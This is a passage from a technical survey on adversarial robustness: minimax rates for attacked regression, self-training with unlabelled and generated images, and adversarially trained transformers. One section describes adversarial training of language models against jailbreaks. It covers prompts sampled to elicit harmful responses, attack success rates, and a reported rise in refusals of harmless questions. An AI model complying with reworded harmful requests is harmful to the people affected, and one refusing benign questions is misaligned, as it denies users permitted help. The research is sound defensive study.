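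Average errors behave differently. An estimator can be badly wrong on a fine grid of isolated points and still have an excellent average squared error, because a random input almost never hits the grid. An adversary can move every input to a grid point. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, therefore divide the cube into cells and fit one polynomial per cell, using the data within a distance h of its centre. Their estimator attains the minimax rate for average squared error under attack,

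n^(−2β/(2β+d)) + ε^(2 min(1, β)).

The estimator is robust because h is the larger of the usual value n^(−1/(2β+d)) and ε, up to constants. Smoothing over a region as wide as the attack adds a bias of order ε^β, but the adversary already causes an error of at least that order. For d = 3, β = 2 and n = 10,000, the two terms of the rate are equal at ε = 0.07, and weaker attacks do not change the order of the error. The estimator needs to know β and ε, but a version that chooses h from the data loses at most a logarithmic factor.

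Peng and Yang leave open whether adversarial training is optimal for this average error. For the largest error (the sup norm), *Sup-Norm Convergence of Deep Neural Network Estimator for Nonparametric Regression* (2023) proves that adversarial training of deep networks attains the minimax rate, provided that the learner preprocesses the data suitably. By the argument about ordinary estimates, the trained network then has the optimal adversarial rate too. Without the preprocessing, adversarial training can be inconsistent. The linear example in which it returns 0.52 θ₀ with unlimited data shows one way this can happen.

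*On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) shows that when the attack radius ε exceeds (n/log n)^(−1/d), the adversarial risk of estimators that fit noisy training data too closely grows without limit as n increases. For d = 3 and n = 10,000, this threshold is 0.10. At that radius, every input has training points within reach, and the adversary can move the input to the one with the most extreme noise. Always predicting zero is then better, because its error stays bounded.

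### The rates side by side

The table omits constants, and its rates measure different errors, so only the comparison within a row is meaningful.

| Estimator | What it knows | Rate | Does robust ERM match it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage, dense (Xing and colleagues) | Linear model, Gaussian inputs, ε | d/n for the distance to θ* | Not in general: with noisy y it can converge to a different vector |
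| Two-stage, sparse (Xing and colleagues) | Also that θ₀ is sparse and covariances decay | s log d/n + n^(−2a/(2a+1)) | No under ℓ2 attack with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance |
| Lasso | That θ₀ is sparse, and the noise level | s log d/n for clean prediction error | Yes with ℓ∞ training and ε of order √(log d/n) (Xie and Huo) |
| Two-phase network (Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues) | That k directions suffice | Robust phase independent of d; total of order d or d² in the cases above | Unproved; training all layers did worse in experiments |
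| Midpoint of a standard estimate (Peng and Yang) | Smoothness β, ε | (log n/n)^(β/(2β+d)) + ε^min(1, β) for the largest error | Yes for deep networks with preprocessing |
| Polynomial in each cell (Peng and Yang) | β and ε, or neither at the cost of a logarithm | n^(−2β/(2β+d)) + ε^(2 min(1, β)) for squared error | Open |

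## Learning the structure from additional data

Building assumptions about the structure of the data into an estimator helps only if they are true. The alternative is to keep the robust ERM objective and add training data, such as unlabelled inputs, images from a generative model or related tasks. The extra data may help just because there is more of it, or because it contains information about the distribution that the original sample lacks.

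### Self-training in the Gaussian model

In the Gaussian model under ℓ∞ attack, the number of examples needed for a low adversarial risk grows as √d, although very few are needed for a low standard risk. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that most of these examples need no labels. They used self-training, an old method in which the learner labels new inputs itself.

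1. Average yᵢxᵢ over the n labelled examples. This gives the weights θ₁ of a rough classifier.
2. Give each unlabelled input x̃ᵢ the pseudo-label ỹᵢ = sign(x̃ᵢ·θ₁).
3. Average ỹᵢx̃ᵢ over the ñ unlabelled inputs, and use the result as the final weights.

No step uses a perturbed example. In this model, a weight vector close enough to μ is both accurate and robust, so the learner only needs to estimate μ well.

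Wrong pseudo-labels do surprisingly little harm. Each unlabelled input is yᵢμ plus noise, so ỹᵢx̃ᵢ is +μ plus noise if the pseudo-label is right and −μ plus noise if it is wrong. If a share p of the pseudo-labels is wrong, the average is

(1 − 2p)μ + averaged noise.

The errors shorten the signal but leave its direction alone, and the length of a weight vector has no effect on a linear classifier. The noise shrinks as 1/√ñ. So ñ pseudo-labelled inputs are worth about (1 − 2p)²ñ correctly labelled ones, which is a ninth of ñ when a third of the labels are wrong. (A little of the noise along θ₁ survives the averaging, because θ₁ chose the pseudo-labels. It affects only one direction out of d, and the proof shows that it is negligible in high dimension.)

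For the theorem, ‖μ‖₂ = √d, σ = (n₀d)^(1/4) and ε < 1/2, where n₀ is roughly the number of labels that gives a useful standard accuracy. If ε²√(d/n₀) is above some constant, n₀ labelled examples and

288 n₀ ε² √(d/n₀)

unlabelled ones give an expected adversarial risk of at most 0.001. When every example has a label, the corresponding bound has 4 in place of 288.

Suppose d = 1,000,000, n₀ = 10 and ε = 0.25, and the coordinates of μ come from N(0, 1). Ten labelled examples give a rough classifier with a standard risk of 0.16 and an adversarial risk of 0.99. The exact formula of Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal implies that no learner that uses only those ten examples can get its expected adversarial risk noticeably below 1/2. Self-training can get it noticeably below 1/2, according to the formula for the adversarial risk of a linear classifier.

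| Unlabelled inputs | Equivalent number of labelled examples | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 93 | 0.71 |
| 500 | 233 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 465 | 0.002 |

The theorem asks for about 57,000 unlabelled inputs here, whereas the direct calculation gives about 1,100.

Unlabelled inputs are enough because they form two clusters, centred at μ and −μ. The learner can estimate μ up to its sign from these inputs, and needs labels only to determine which cluster is +1. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) independently reached the same conclusion for a Gaussian mixture. The gain in this model comes from sample size, since the learner has no prior information about μ.

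This approach depends on the unlabelled inputs coming from the right distribution. Carmon and colleagues also analyse the case where only a share α of them carry signal and the rest are noise centred on zero. The learner then needs 1/α² times as many unlabelled inputs in total, so four times as many if half are irrelevant.

### Unlabelled photographs

For neural networks, Carmon and colleagues train a classifier in the ordinary way on the labelled images, use it to label the new ones, and then train a second network robustly on everything. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled part of a large web collection, from which they used a classifier to select 500,000 more images resembling the ten classes. At ε = 8/255, accuracy under their strongest attack was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for TRADES without the extra images. Clean accuracy also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%. Ordinary self-training on the same images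 reached 96.4% clean accuracy but 0% under attack, so the robust loss is still needed.

Returns diminished quickly, and 100,000 extra images gave about half the gain of 500,000. Labels mattered much less. A network trained with labels for only 8,000 of the CIFAR-10 images, plus the unlabelled images, was more robust than one trained on all 50,000 labelled images alone.

SVHN, a data set of street-number images, allows a cleaner comparison because it has 531,000 extra training images whose labels one can hide. At ε = 4/255, accuracy under attack was 75.3% with the 73,000 core images, 86.0% with the extra images and pseudo-labels, and 86.4% with the extra images and their true labels. Nearly all of the 11-point gain therefore comes from more inputs. Weak attacks could exaggerate such gains, but Carmon and colleagues also found a 5-point improvement on CIFAR-10 with a method that certifies accuracy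 against every perturbation of size 2/255.

### Images from a generator trained on the same data

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, replaced the web images with images from a generative model trained only on the original training set. Robustness again improved substantially. Even unrealistic images drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution helped somewhat.

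This is puzzling at first, because such a generator has no information about the distribution beyond the training set. Training the generator and then the classifier is itself a learning rule applied to the same n examples, so any lower bound that holds for all learners still applies. In the Gaussian model, one can estimate μ by μ̂, the average of yᵢxᵢ over the training set, and generate unlimited data from N(yμ̂, σ²I). Robust ERM with the linear loss depends on the data only through this average, which is μ̂ for the generated data as well, so it returns the same classifier as it does on the training set.

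A generator can help if it has useful assumptions built in. If all coordinates of μ are equal and the generator is built on that assumption, it can average over coordinates as well as examples and produce data from a much better estimate of μ. Robust ERM then benefits from the assumption without any change to its objective. Together, the generator and robust ERM form a two-stage estimator that uses the structure of the data. For photographs, the assumptions are implicit in the generator's architecture and training, and nobody has stated them explicitly.

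Xing, Song and Cheng (2022), in *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?*, analyse adversarial training with generated data for linear and logistic regression under ℓ2 attack. A classifier or regression model trained on clean data assigns pseudo-labels to the generated examples, and adversarial training then uses both real and generated examples. To leading order, the excess adversarial risk is the sum of a term due to the pseudo-labels, a term due to the generator and their cross term.

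The error added by pseudo-labels comes from errors in the clean model. Without an attack, training on unlimited pseudo-labelled data gains nothing, because it returns the clean model that produced the labels. Under attack, the robust solution is less sensitive to those errors. In the earlier regression example with uncorrelated inputs and ε = 1, the best robust coefficients are half the true ones, so an error in the estimated coefficients is also halved, and its square falls to a quarter.

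The robust solution also depends on the covariance Σ of the inputs, which a learner can estimate without labels. Xing, Song and Cheng prove a lower bound with one term for the error in estimating the true coefficients and another, proportional to ε², for the error in estimating Σ. At this rate, unlabelled data reduces only the second term, which is zero when there is no attack. In the sparse regression example with slowly decaying covariances, the term for Σ was 0.11 at n = 2,000. Another 98,000 unlabelled inputs would lower it to about 0.04.

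More generated data removes the variance part of the generator's error but not the squared bias. Estimating a mean shows when this bias is harmful. The average of 100 real observations with variance 1 has an expected squared error of 0.010. Suppose that generated observations have the same variance but are too high by 0.15 on average.

| Generated observations | Expected squared error of the pooled average |
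|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 |
| 20 | 0.0090 |
| 100 | 0.0106 |
| Unlimited | 0.0225 |

A few biased observations help, but many of them outweigh the real ones unless the two sources are weighted. Giving the real average a weight of 0.69 and the unlimited generated data 0.31 reduces the error to 0.0069. Xing, Song and Cheng likewise conclude that more generated data is always better if the weights are right, and propose an algorithm that adjusts them during training.

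Their main theorem assumes that the generator is independent of the labelled sample, which is false when the generator was trained on that sample. They analyse generators trained this way case by case, and find that such a generator can help when it uses information about the inputs, such as a parametric form, that ordinary adversarial training cannot use. Xing later extended the analysis of two-stage training to two-layer networks in *Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression*.

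### Results on CIFAR-10

The table lists accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 under AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks that makes results comparable.

| Training | Additional images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES (2019) | None | 53.1% |
| Carmon and colleagues (2019) | 500,000 from the web | 59.5% |
| *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) | No external images | 64.2% |
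| Gowal and colleagues (2021) | Generated | 66% |
| Training with a better image generator (2023) | Generated | 70.7% |
| Bartoldson and co-workers (2024) | Generated | 74% |

Carmon's network scores 59.5% here, rather than the 62.5% in the original paper, because AutoAttack is stronger than the attacks used there. Clean accuracy improved over the same period, from 89.7% for Carmon's network to about 94% for Bartoldson's.

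The table cannot separate the effects of sample size and knowledge of the distribution, because the networks also grew and the training recipes changed. The 2023 result is better evidence because the researchers kept almost the same training pipeline as in 2021 but switched to a newer diffusion model, which generates images from random noise step by step. Its images looked no different, but their statistics were closer to those of real images (an FID score of 1.97 instead of 3.17, where lower is better). A more accurate estimate of the distribution therefore seems to matter in its own right.

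Bartoldson and co-workers fitted scaling laws for model size, data size and generator quality, and predicted that accuracy on attacked images would plateau near 90%. They estimated that people would also reach only about 90%, because some attacks change an image so much that its original label is no longer right. Part of the remaining error then comes from scoring these images against their original labels, and no amount of data would remove it.

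### Sampling prompts for language models

Language models also undergo adversarial training, to stop them from giving harmful answers to cleverly worded requests. The training data is usually a short, fixed list of harmful requests. The trained model may refuse all of them but comply when the same request is in the past tense or another language. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, attribute this failure to the difference between the training sample and the population of prompts. Their method, distributional adversarial training, samples the training prompts from a generative model.

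The generator is a diffusion language model, which models prompts and responses jointly and can therefore produce prompts for a given response. Let y be a harmful response from a fixed set and x a prompt sampled for it. The objective is to minimise

average over y and x of max over δ of [ log p(y | x + δ) − log p(refusal | x + δ) ] + λ · KL.

The adversary adds a perturbation δ to the numerical vectors that represent the prompt's words, trying to make the harmful response more likely than a refusal. The KL term penalises changes in the model's behaviour on ordinary conversations. The method is robust ERM with a penalty, on a sample that the generator has enlarged. The classification theory sets a radius for δ, whereas Hu and colleagues limit the attack only by its number of steps.

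For each harmful behaviour, they sampled 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best against the model they were about to train, which gave 1,600 prompts in all. The table gives the share of 100 test behaviours for which an attack succeeded. MixAT and continuous adversarial training are earlier methods, and the inpainting attack samples prompts from a diffusion model.

| Model | Training | Best of four other attacks | Inpainting attack | Any attack |
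|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Continuous adversarial training | 13% | 88% | 88% |
| Llama3-8B | MixAT | 4% | 77% | 77% |
| Llama3-8B | Distributional | 8% | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MixAT | 5% | 75% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distributional | 5% | 14% | 18% |

The reductions from 77% to 36% and from 75% to 18% are large, but they come entirely from the inpainting attack, which generates prompts by the same method as the training data. The earlier defences already stopped most of the other attacks. The results show that the model generalises to new prompts from this kind of generator, but they are weaker evidence about prompts from other sources.

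The trained models also answered fewer harmless questions that sound dangerous. On a test of this, Llama3-8B's score fell from 0.66 to 0.46, the same score as with continuous adversarial training. Qwen2.5-14B's score fell from 0.75 to 0.46, compared with 0.54 with continuous adversarial training. General knowledge scores changed little for Llama3-8B and fell by up to 5 points for Qwen2.5-14B.

Hu and colleagues separately varied the number of training prompts and their quality, meaning their effectiveness against the target model. Training on one good prompt per behaviour stopped 46% of inpainting attacks, and training on 16 stopped 78%. Training on 16 of the least effective prompts per behaviour stopped 39%, fewer than a single good prompt did. Both sample size and the choice of distribution therefore contribute. Because quality was defined by effectiveness, the comparison doesn't isolate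 how closely the prompts match natural language. The generator had also learned from a large body of text, which gave it outside knowledge that Gowal's image generator did not have.

Hu and colleagues prove that if the absolute value of the robust loss never exceeds M, the risk on generated prompts differs from the risk on real ones by at most 2Mv, where v is the average total variation distance between the two distributions of prompts for a given response. This distance lies between 0 and 1, and the bound is vacuous at 1. They do not measure v. The theorem also concerns the generator's full distribution, whereas training uses 1,600 prompts selected for effectiveness.

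### Learning what related tasks have in common

Extra data can also come from other tasks. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studies a transformer that is given N clean labelled examples of a new task and a perturbed input to classify. Its parameters stay fixed, so it must infer the task from the examples, which is called in-context learning.

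Every task is a pair of Gaussian classes in d dimensions with the same mean μ and covariance Σ, except that each task rotates the whole picture in its own random way. For an ℓ2 attack of radius ρ < ‖μ‖₂, the best weights before the rotation are

(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, with τ chosen so that τ‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ‖₂ = ρ.

This is the robust optimum that Dan, Wei and Ravikumar estimate with their plug-in method. The transformer has to approximate it from the examples. Its attention layers are linear, without the usual softmax, and each layer can multiply its current weights by second moments of the examples. With enough examples, L layers can build combinations of μ, Σμ, …, Σ^(L−1)μ. One of these can equal the optimum if L is at least r, the number of distinct eigenvalues of Σ in whose eigenspaces μ has a nonzero component.

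Pretraining is robust ERM with whole tasks as training examples: it minimises the average worst-case loss over T tasks, with one attacked input per task. Suppose that L ≥ r, the loss is smooth, convex and decreasing like the logistic loss, and the parameters have a sufficiently large size limit. Kumano proves that for every rotation, including ones absent from pretraining, the excess adversarial risk over all classifiers is with high probability at most of order

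1/√T + 1/N.

The constants depend on d, L, μ, Σ and the attack radius. The theorem is about exact minimisers, but Kumano also proves that gradient flow reaches the optimum for a two-layer version with only one trained matrix.

If r ≥ 2 and the attack radius is positive, standard pretraining does not reach the robust optimum, even with unlimited tasks and examples. Under the same conditions, adversarial pretraining loses some standard accuracy, however much data it uses. The earlier Gaussian example with two coordinates of unequal variance has r = 2, so two layers are enough. With unlimited data, standard pretraining reaches the standard optimum of that example and adversarial pretraining reaches the robust one. Adversarial pretraining therefore lowers the adversarial risk from 0.50 to 0.046 and raises the standard risk from almost zero to 0.007.

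This difference comes from the objective, not from sample size or knowledge of the distribution, since both transformers have unlimited data from the same tasks. In the bound, the 1/√T term is the error from learning what the tasks share, and the 1/N term is the error from finding the rotation of the new task. The plug-in estimator of Dan and colleagues also has an excess risk of order 1/N for fixed d, without any pretraining tasks, so pretraining doesn't improve the order of the error in N. The benefit of pretraining is that a new task needs no adversarial training of its own.

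Robustness still requires more examples when the shared structure is known. Kumano shows that when ‖μ‖₂ is of order √d and exceeds the attack radius by only a constant, a single example brings the expected standard risk within a fixed distance of its optimum for large d, while the adversarial risk needs of order √d examples. This holds even for the best possible parameters, chosen with full knowledge of μ and Σ, because the transformer still has to find the rotation.

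Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention on pairs of image classes and tested them on unseen classes. On Caltech-256, adversarial pretraining raised accuracy under attack from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised accuracy under attack from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. The theorem covers neither softmax attention nor photographs, and it requires all tasks to share one μ and one Σ. Kumano discloses that generative AI tools supplied critical ingredients of the proofs.
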